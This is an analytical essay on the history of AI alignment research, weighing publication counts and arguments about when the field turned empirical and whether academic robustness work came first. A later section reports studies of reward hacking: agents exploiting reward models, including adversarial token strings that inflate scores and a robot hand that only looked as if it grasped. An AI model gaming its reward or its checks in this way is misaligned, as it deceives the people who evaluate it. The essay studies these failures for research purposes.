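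The objection that the theorists themselves never turned to experiments is about half right. Christiano is a clear counterexample, since he went from papers on agent foundations to experiments with human feedback within a few years. MIRI is a partial one. It spent roughly 2017 to 2020 on what it now calls an "engineering-heavy" set of directions, then gave them up because they failed. Still, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have accepted the reasons that Amodei and colleagues gave for working on present-day systems, and most of the people running experiments in 2022 had not been theorists in 2014.

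A community can change its normal way of working by recruiting new people, as the invented field did while its number of theory papers stayed at 18, provided that it remains the same community. The alignment community of 2014 turned to experiments only if the newcomers joined it rather than forming a separate group with a similar name, and the social evidence suggests that they joined it. MIRI helped to set up a shared workspace for Redwood and other organisations, described itself as a fan of Redwood's, and often sent it researchers and engineers who did not fit MIRI's own unusual requirements.

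P3 therefore holds as a claim about what the community mostly did before 2017. It gives less support to the familiar story that theorists saw the limits of theory, because few of the original theorists ever said they had.

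## What publication counts show

Participants remember experimental papers becoming the majority in the alignment community sometime between 2018 and 2022. A count should date the shift better than memory. Several teams have counted AI safety research, but none set out to measure when researchers started running experiments, and their totals for the same year can differ by a factor of several hundred.

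### Three totals for 2019

A tracker released in July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class included only work on frontier AI and misalignment, and excluded work on reliability, explanation, ethics and fairness. The model put nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 in the safety class.

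Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with annual output growing 312% over that period. ETO had analysts label a sample of articles, used the labels to develop a classifier, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in a large collection of scholarly work.

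ETO's summaries give totals for whole periods, so the 2019 figure has to be estimated. Growth of 312% from 2018 to 2023 works out to about 33% a year at a steady rate, and a total of 45,000 articles then implies roughly 3,300 in 2018 and 4,400 in 2019. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives yearly figures from ETO's previous edition, rising from around 1,800 in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022. Steady growth between those two would put 2019 nearer 3,200. ETO noted an especially big jump in 2023, so growth was not steady, and a fair range for 2019 is 3,000 to 5,000.

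A third count, from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, falls in between. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two people compiled the database as a side project, partly to help donors judge safety organisations. They included papers motivated by the safety of such systems, whether or not the papers were peer-reviewed.

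| Count | What it admits | Papers for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | Work on frontier AI and misalignment at three conferences | 9 |
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | Technical papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI, from any venue | 92 |
| ETO | Articles on making AI systems work as intended, with few bad side effects | About 3,000–5,000 |

ETO's estimate is larger than the total number of papers the three conferences accepted that year, so most of ETO's articles must have appeared elsewhere, and a broader definition can't be the whole explanation.

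A rough calculation separates the effect of ETO's definition from the effect of counting more venues. ETO classifies about 2% of all AI research as safety research. If 2% of the 2,701 conference papers met its definition, that would be 54 papers, six times the tracker's nine. The remaining increase from 54 papers to 4,400, a factor of about 80, comes from looking beyond three conferences. Leading conferences probably published more than their share of work on adversarial examples, and if so, the definition matters more than this calculation suggests.

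### What the definitions do to theory

ETO defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This definition covers adversarial examples, distribution shift, explanation, bias, alignment and the testing of systems in use, so a paper on why an image classifier fails on noisy photographs would clearly qualify.

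ETO usually leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count as AI safety research. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for future work are also less likely to qualify. These rules are sensible for tracking work on deployed systems, but they exclude much of what the alignment community wrote before 2017. ETO's collection would therefore look fairly empirical in any year, whatever the community was doing.

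ETO's lists of the most productive organisations also show that it is mostly counting academic and industrial machine learning. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon published the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588). The ten most productive companies include the engineering firm Robert Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. We can therefore learn little about the alignment community from the growth in ETO's count.

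The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* has the opposite bias. Its compilers left out any paper that researchers would probably have written even without concerns about transformative AI, and they gave research on adversarial examples as a typical case. They also found many papers by asking safety organisations for lists. Of the 92 technical papers for 2019, 73 came from those organisations.

In the comments, a robustness researcher pointed out that the database included one 2019 paper by Hendrycks but not another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that the first had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought the early adversarial-example papers by Szegedy and by Goodfellow should be included too. One of the compilers added the missing Hendrycks paper but expected to drop it at the next review, and said he would also drop most of DeepMind's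 robustness work.

The two disagreed about P2. They had the same papers, and the compiler's rule would exclude most of those behind the academic half of the priority claim before the count began.

### When the growth seems to start

Counts that go back further mostly show growth from the mid-2010s. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase since 2015. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant.

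Most of that growth came from papers on interpretability and explanation. The journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems" was a more common keyword than "genetic algorithms". Juric and colleagues gave up on counting verification papers because their searches returned too much irrelevant material, so their count misses some of the papers most likely to qualify as early academic safety research. They also warn that much interesting work appeared only in blogs and comments.

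In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used citations to find work that keywords alone would miss. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown centre that also runs ETO. They started with a map of science that groups papers into clusters by their citations. They searched it for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained safety keywords and at least half were about AI, then checked titles and abstracts by hand. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers in total.

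The three robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014. The number of papers grew slowly from around 2015 and much faster from around 2017. The two most cited were one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Goodfellow and colleagues. Anyone who used this graph to date the start of robustness research would get the date that Biggio and Roli reject, and would miss the earlier spam papers.

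Part of the explanation is that the early field was small, but the method also favours recent work. Toner and Acharya chose their keywords from summaries of recent progress, and in the first round of checks they read only titles from the previous five years. A line of research that flourished in 2005 and then faded would almost certainly have been missed.

Reward learning has the longest record of the topics in Toner and Acharya's data. Its clusters had a steady flow of papers in the early 2010s, and their three most cited works date from 2000 (Ng and Russell), 2004 (Abbeel and Ng) and 2009. But Toner and Acharya thought reward learning might be a "more awkward fit" with AI safety than their other topics, because much of it had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

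They found one more cluster by accident. It held 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, and they judged about 41% of them relevant to safety. Its most cited works included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Concrete Problems* was written for machine-learning researchers and discusses robustness at length, yet its citations placed it in the same cluster as *Superintelligence*. This is modest evidence for P4, since it suggests that writing about AI risk still had its own citation network several years after the two groups began to mix.

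Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found increasing growth in the number of AI safety papers since 2016. Their graph of papers per year starts in 2015. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The searches produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential ones added 117. They kept 383 of these. The search would have missed a paper on spam filters unless it used one of those words.

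These dates are close to 2015–16, when some participants say the alignment community turned empirical, but they mark growth in the number of papers rather than a shift toward experiments. If a field grows from 20 papers a year to 200 and the share reporting experiments stays at 80%, it has grown without becoming more empirical. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that the spread of deep learning partly caused the growth they found.

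### Whose papers they were

The conference tracker starts too late to test the priority claim, but it shows how the two groups' shares changed afterwards. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% (999 of 11,979) in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. Much of the increase came in 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370.

The tracker's makers also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or about 16%. The number of linked papers had grown, but most papers now came from researchers with no visible connection to these groups.

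The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2019 share is based on only nine papers, and reclassifying one would move it by 11 percentage points. The 2026 figure is a minimum, since the search covered only listed organisations and could miss a credit deep in an appendix. The direction of the change still fits Krueger's account of language models drawing other AI researchers into safety.

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic among the tracker's safety papers from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is weak evidence that academic machine learning led the field while the alignment community was turning to experiments, because the tracker found only 105 safety papers in those three years. It classed 298 papers as adversarial robustness across all eight years, whereas Toner and Acharya's largest cluster alone had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples.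 The tracker covers far fewer venues, but its narrower definition probably also excluded much robustness research.

### Theory against experiment

The chronology that places the "prosaic turn" in 2020–21 comes closest to showing that theory gave way to experiment. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including publications, grants and the founding of organisations, grouped by research direction. "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

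The first of those percentages, 67%, is six of nine events. Each of the five events from before 2013 was the founding of an organisation. The chronology starts from the alignment community's institutions, and the compiler warns that the numbers reflect how much he or she collected, with recent years covered in far more detail.

Adding just six experimental papers from between 2005 and 2013 would lower the share of foundations and strategy from 67% to 40%. Lowd and Meek published two of the six, Knox and Stone two, and Biggio's and Szegedy's groups one each.

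The chronology's categories are also based on topic, which is only a rough guide to method. Value learning comes under foundations and strategy, though some researchers in that area ran experiments. For years, much of the work on scalable oversight consisted of proposals, but it comes under technical safety.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classified papers directly by method. They called a paper theoretical if its main conclusions came from proofs, philosophical arguments, literature reviews or untested frameworks, and applied if they came from empirical evidence. Classifying papers this way is very close to asking what could overturn their main claims. The largest category was empirically tested algorithms, while about 10% of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs, often without any tests. The published comparison of theoretical and applied work is not broken down by year, and the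 review excludes forums, so it can't be used to date either group's turn to empirical work.

For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 forum posts and 707 preprints on alignment and used software to sort them into five clusters by subject. Theoretical work appeared mostly as forum posts and applied work mostly as preprints. A historian who counts only papers will therefore see the more experimental part of the community and is likely to date the community's turn to empirical work too early.

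Some invented percentages show how large the error could be. Suppose 60% of the preprints were empirical but only 10% of the posts. Counting preprints alone would give an empirical majority, but counting every item equally would put the empirical share at 22%. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* notes that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. If four posts counted as one paper, the share would be 38%.

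Leaving out blog posts may also create false trends. In the same database, technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Its compilers could not explain the fall and suspected that their coverage of 2020 was incomplete. When they included blog posts, the total rose instead.

### A count that would test the priority claim

Nobody seems to have done the count needed to assess the priority claim, but it would not be especially difficult. Researchers would first list each community's members for each year, using funding, venues, co-authors and the other tests of membership, with people such as Christiano in both lists. They would then collect everything those people wrote that year on making AI systems safe, robust or responsive to human wishes, including workshop papers, technical reports and substantial forum posts.

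Hamermesh's method for economics would keep the work manageable. Researchers would sample every third year from 2001 to 2022, or eight years, and read up to 100 documents per community in each year, for a total of at most 1,600. The alignment community may have produced fewer than 100 documents in some early years, and the researchers would then read them all.

Two people would code each document independently, without knowing which community it came from. They would record:

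- which of the five grades its main claim falls under;
- whether it gives preventing harm from AI as a reason for the work, in its own words at the time;
- how long it is, so that the researchers can weight posts and papers in more than one way.

The second item, a paper's stated motive, keeps hindsight from affecting how the paper is classified. According to the chronology, preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the technique became standard practice, and by then people had largely stopped regarding it as a safety topic. Research on spam filters, by contrast, came to be regarded as a safety topic only later. Coding the stated motive would apply the same rule to both cases.

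A language model could do much of the reading, as the conference tracker shows. It would need the full texts, because an abstract rarely makes clear whether a simulation could have contradicted the theorem it accompanies. The sample coded by humans would then be used to check the model's work.

A sample of 100 documents has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points when the true share is near half. That is precise enough to distinguish a community that is 30% empirical from one that is 60% empirical, but not to identify the year in which experiments became the majority. Any sample would miss the experiments that MIRI ran privately after 2017, so it would slightly underestimate the alignment community's empirical share for those years.

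The claim that academics came first would hold if academic papers with a stated safety motive were mostly empirical in an earlier sampled year than the alignment community's papers were. It might fail because so few academic papers from before 2016 would qualify. If papers didn't have to state a safety motive, the claim would very probably hold.

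## Whether the earlier academic work changes alignment's own date

Even if academics did empirical work first, the date of the alignment community's turn would not change, because the turn is a change in what that community does. The earlier work could still change the broader history. If academics were already studying the same problem, experiments on alignment began before alignment researchers ran any. If academic practice also caused the turn, a history of alignment should start in the universities.

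Relevance and influence need separate evidence, since a paper can bear on a problem without anyone who works on that problem having read it.

### Leech's estimate

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) makes the fullest case that the academic work is relevant to alignment. Leech was responding to a common claim in effective altruism that hardly anyone worked on AI safety. He thought the usual headcounts left out academics whose work on current systems would help with advanced ones, whether or not they intended it to.

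His argument needs what he calls the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning AGI. He estimated the share of academic AI research that is relevant to alignment as

**(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)**

- **C** is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable.
- **S** is the share that makes current systems safer.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that also helps to make current systems safer.
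- **SL** is the share of work on the safety of current systems that also helps with advanced ones.

Leech applied this share to the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists he thought were working on AI. He then assumed their relevant work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI. Even so, he estimated that academia contributed at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as the alignment organisations and company safety teams.

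The result depends heavily on SL, which appears in both terms. In an invented example with 90,000 academics, C at 90%, S at 2%, and CS and SL at 10% each, the relevant share is 1.1%, or 990 people. After the 80% discount, they are equivalent to 198 people working directly on alignment, about twice the contribution of an alignment community with 100 full-time researchers. Lowering SL to 1% cuts the 198 to about 20. Leech accepts that the relevance of academic work would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety are really different kinds of problem.

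He said he had high confidence in "a notable contribution" but low confidence in the particular estimates. After reading the replies, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

He also listed academic work that he thought had helped. The list includes inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and adversarial training, which all involved early experiments. But it also includes AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and Gödel machines (2003), an idealised account of programs that improve themselves after proving that the change is worthwhile. Both are theoretical work much like MIRI's. The list is therefore better evidence that academics reached some of alignment's problems first than that they reached them through experiments.

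Some people in the alignment community would judge all research by its technical content and ignore its motive. Leech's example of the Stanford Center for AI Safety fits this view, since he found it working on many relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. Ignoring motive is a sensible rule for deciding what to read, but it removes the main obstacle to P2 only by turning P2 into a claim about usefulness, so the size of the benefit matters a great deal.

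### How much the motive matters

A commenter called Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needed "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He also cited Leech's own list as evidence against him, since it had nine academic contributions from two decades and Leech thought two pieces of alignment research from 2019 were more significant.

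Buck guessed that the alignment community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, that would make the 990 academics equivalent to about 43 alignment researchers, so the discount would be 96% instead of 80%. Academics would still have contributed 30% of the value, which is a lot given that they were mostly trying to do something else. Buck and Leech disagree more about how much relevant work academics did than about whether they did any.

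Another commenter, Vojta, was unsure how much usefulness a project loses when the researcher has never heard of the danger, and could imagine a loss of 10% or 98%. With the same invented numbers, the academics would be worth 891 alignment researchers at a 10% loss and 20 at a 98% loss. Nobody in the discussion had data to narrow this range. Leech said his model would be much more useful if someone could replace the headcount with any measure of progress on the real problem.

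A third commenter compared alignment with animal welfare. Universities employ many people who study animals, and some of their findings bear on which animals can suffer, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected, or to date research on it from the first experiment in zoology. The comparison is a good argument against counting a whole discipline as alignment research just because parts of it turned out to be useful. It is less persuasive for reward learning, where the academics were at least trying to get machines to do what people wanted.

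### Whether robustness touches the hard part

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares gives a stronger reason to doubt the relevance of academic work. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people invented birth control. In the preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that learning how to aim an AGI at all looked harder to him than deciding where to aim it. He therefore asks whether a research plan would help keep a system pointed at a chosen goal through that change.

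The post includes an exchange about image classifiers that is close to an argument about academic robustness research. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had published a benchmark in which every labelled photograph shows a face with a matching word written on it. In the unlabelled photographs, the word can contradict the face. For example, a smiling face can have "SAD" written across it. A good algorithm should detect that the labels could refer to either feature and ask a person which was meant.

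In reply to their general approach, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that alignment overlaps with the robustness of narrow systems but "isn't just a scaled-up version of those". He compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Soares thought asking about ambiguous data was worth implementing, but shallow. Asking helps specify a goal, but he wanted to know how to make a very capable system pursue a specified goal at all.

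Gorman agreed that the problems were different, but thought researchers had to scale alignment down to something they could study now. Armstrong went further, concluding after many years on the subject that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful but had "(temporarily?) run their course", and that the next insights would come from practical experiments. He is one of the few theorists to cite the limits of theory as a reason for turning to experiments.

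A historian can't use Soares's standard against the academics alone, because Soares also applies it to his own community. He thought that most of the alignment field, weighted by hours worked, was not trying to solve the problems he expected to be fatal, except for interpretability and a few theoretical projects. If work on robustness fails his test, so do many of the experiments in the alignment community's empirical turn. Anyone who dates that turn to 2016 or 2021 is therefore using a looser standard of relevance, and it would be hard to define one that includes gridworlds but excludes all the earlier academic work.

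### A reward model under attack

In RLHF, an agent sometimes finds bad answers that its reward model scores highly. This failure illustrates the dispute because it has two correct descriptions. A robustness researcher would say that the reward model misjudges inputs chosen to fool it, as a classifier misjudges an adversarial example. An alignment researcher would say that the agent is pursuing something other than what people wanted.

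Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. One way to exploit a small model is to generate n answers and keep the one it likes best. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score followed

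**R(d) = d × (α − β × d)**

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, reaches a peak when d is α/2β, and then falls.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Keeping the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a score of 1. Keeping the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 but lowers the score to 0.66, even though the small model rates these answers higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data with n up to 1,000 before testing it up to 60,000, so it could easily have failed the test.

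They call adversarial robustness a "very closely related" field and cite Szegedy and colleagues. They interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as an improvement in robustness. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) connects the two more closely by describing the time until an agent starts exploiting a reward model as the only known reliable measure of that model's robustness.

FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, generalised the point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals use helper systems to train or check the main one, and they fail if the main system can exploit the helpers. Making systems more capable may not remove this weakness. FAR.AI's researchers had trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train a superhuman Go program, and it beat the program in 97% of games.

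This is good evidence that robustness is part of the alignment problem, but other evidence suggests it is only part. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment omits the gap between people's judgements and what people really want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A perfectly robust reward model would have kept rewarding the hand for this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that an agent can learn a bad solution even when the reward model accurately reflects people's evaluations.

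Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested reward models that score each step of a mathematical argument. They first used gradients, as attackers of image classifiers do, to search for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the score of a flawed solution. One small model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, but the score from a model in the Qwen family fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

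They then trained agents on the reward models' scores alone, using problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Agents reached scores above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Even the Qwen model had a weakness, as its agent learned to avoid mistakes by writing very little and nothing of substance. Passing a standard robustness test therefore did not make the Qwen model safe to train against, though a broader idea of robustness would cover this failure too.

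This evidence suggests that some of the academic work was about the same problem. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who probed a filter with test messages, was in much the same position as an agent that tries answers and sees how they score. Their experiments don't show whether the filter's labels captured what its users valued, and they have no bearing on Soares's sharp left turn.

### Three explanations for the turn

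Alignment researchers may have turned to experiments because ideas and people came to them from universities, because funders and company labs chose to support experiments, or because language models gave them something worth experimenting on. All three explanations could be true, but each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | Citations | Careers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Early alignment experiments build on academic methods and repeat academic reasons for experimenting | Experimenters bring their habits with them from university groups | Gradual, following academic progress |
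| Funders and laboratories | Papers share agendas and acknowledge the same backers | Theorists start experimenting when they join a laboratory or get a grant | Soon after new laboratories and grants |
| Language models | Papers build on particular models, such as GPT-3 | People switch at about the same time, wherever they work | From about 2019, and faster after 2020 |

The citations show that academic work influenced the method. Christiano and colleagues list ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They also thank Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, who had co-written one of the ten, for reading drafts. But the Christiano group's reasons for wanting the method came mostly from outside academic machine learning. Of the three works they cite on misaligned objectives, only Russell's came entirely from that field.

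Co-authorship, which Roytburg and Miller trust more than citations, points to the companies. The human-preferences paper has six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and they thank both companies for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". Later citations provide little evidence about causes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites both Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper and *Concrete Problems*, which shows that researchers now draw on both literatures, but not what influenced researchers ten years earlier.

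Researchers' careers suggest that the laboratories mattered more than the universities in making alignment research empirical. Christiano had ties to Berkeley, but his best-known early experiment came after he joined OpenAI. If university research habits had been enough, he might have started sooner. MIRI's abandoned engineering work shows that money was not enough either. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter observed that Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability. The essay's author replied that academics had produced other important kinds of interpretability methods, such as SHAP and LIME.

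Academics' hostility toward the alignment community also makes it unlikely that they persuaded it to run experiments. On a panel published as *Current Issues in AI Safety*, Krueger recalled that machine-learning researchers were "very hostile" when concern about advanced AI first reached them, around the time of Bostrom's book. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion you feel toward somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". People can borrow methods from a group that dislikes them, but they are less likely to adopt its view of how to do research.

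The earlier academic work can't by itself explain when alignment research became empirical. Inverse reinforcement learning had been available since 2000 and learning from human comparisons since about 2011, but the alignment community's first well-known experiments came in 2016–17. One could reasonably argue that the academic work had a delayed influence, because the older methods needed hand-picked features and only became interesting once deep learning removed that need. However, much of that deep learning came from company laboratories.

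Progress in language models can't explain the gridworlds or the backflipping robot, which came before GPT-3, but it explains much better why experiments became the normal way of working. The experiment by Gao and colleagues needed language models both to write the answers and to judge them. A later commenter on Leech's essay, who tested AI systems in hospital radiology clinics, complained that the alignment community had moved away from agent foundations. He had heard that the main cause was concern that scaling up language models would make them dangerous, and he singled out Open Philanthropy for funding the new work. This is hearsay, but it fits the dates and suggests that funders were partly responding to the models.

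The explanations therefore seem to fit different thresholds. Academic methods and company laboratories account for the first experiments, and language models account for most of the spread from 2019 onwards, with help from funders and new organisations. This judgement is based on a handful of papers and careers. Interviews with the people who ran experiments between 2016 and 2022 could test it, particularly if they covered what each person had read and who was paying them.

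Only some of the earlier work is relevant to alignment, and only some of that influenced the field. Research on fooling fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes came before the spam papers, but it is hard to see how its results apply to training an agent. Lowd and Meek's results do bear on reward models, but there is little sign that alignment researchers learned from them. Akrour, Wilson and their colleagues did influence the alignment community, but their work better explains how the community's first experiments with human feedback were possible than why anyone there wanted to run them.
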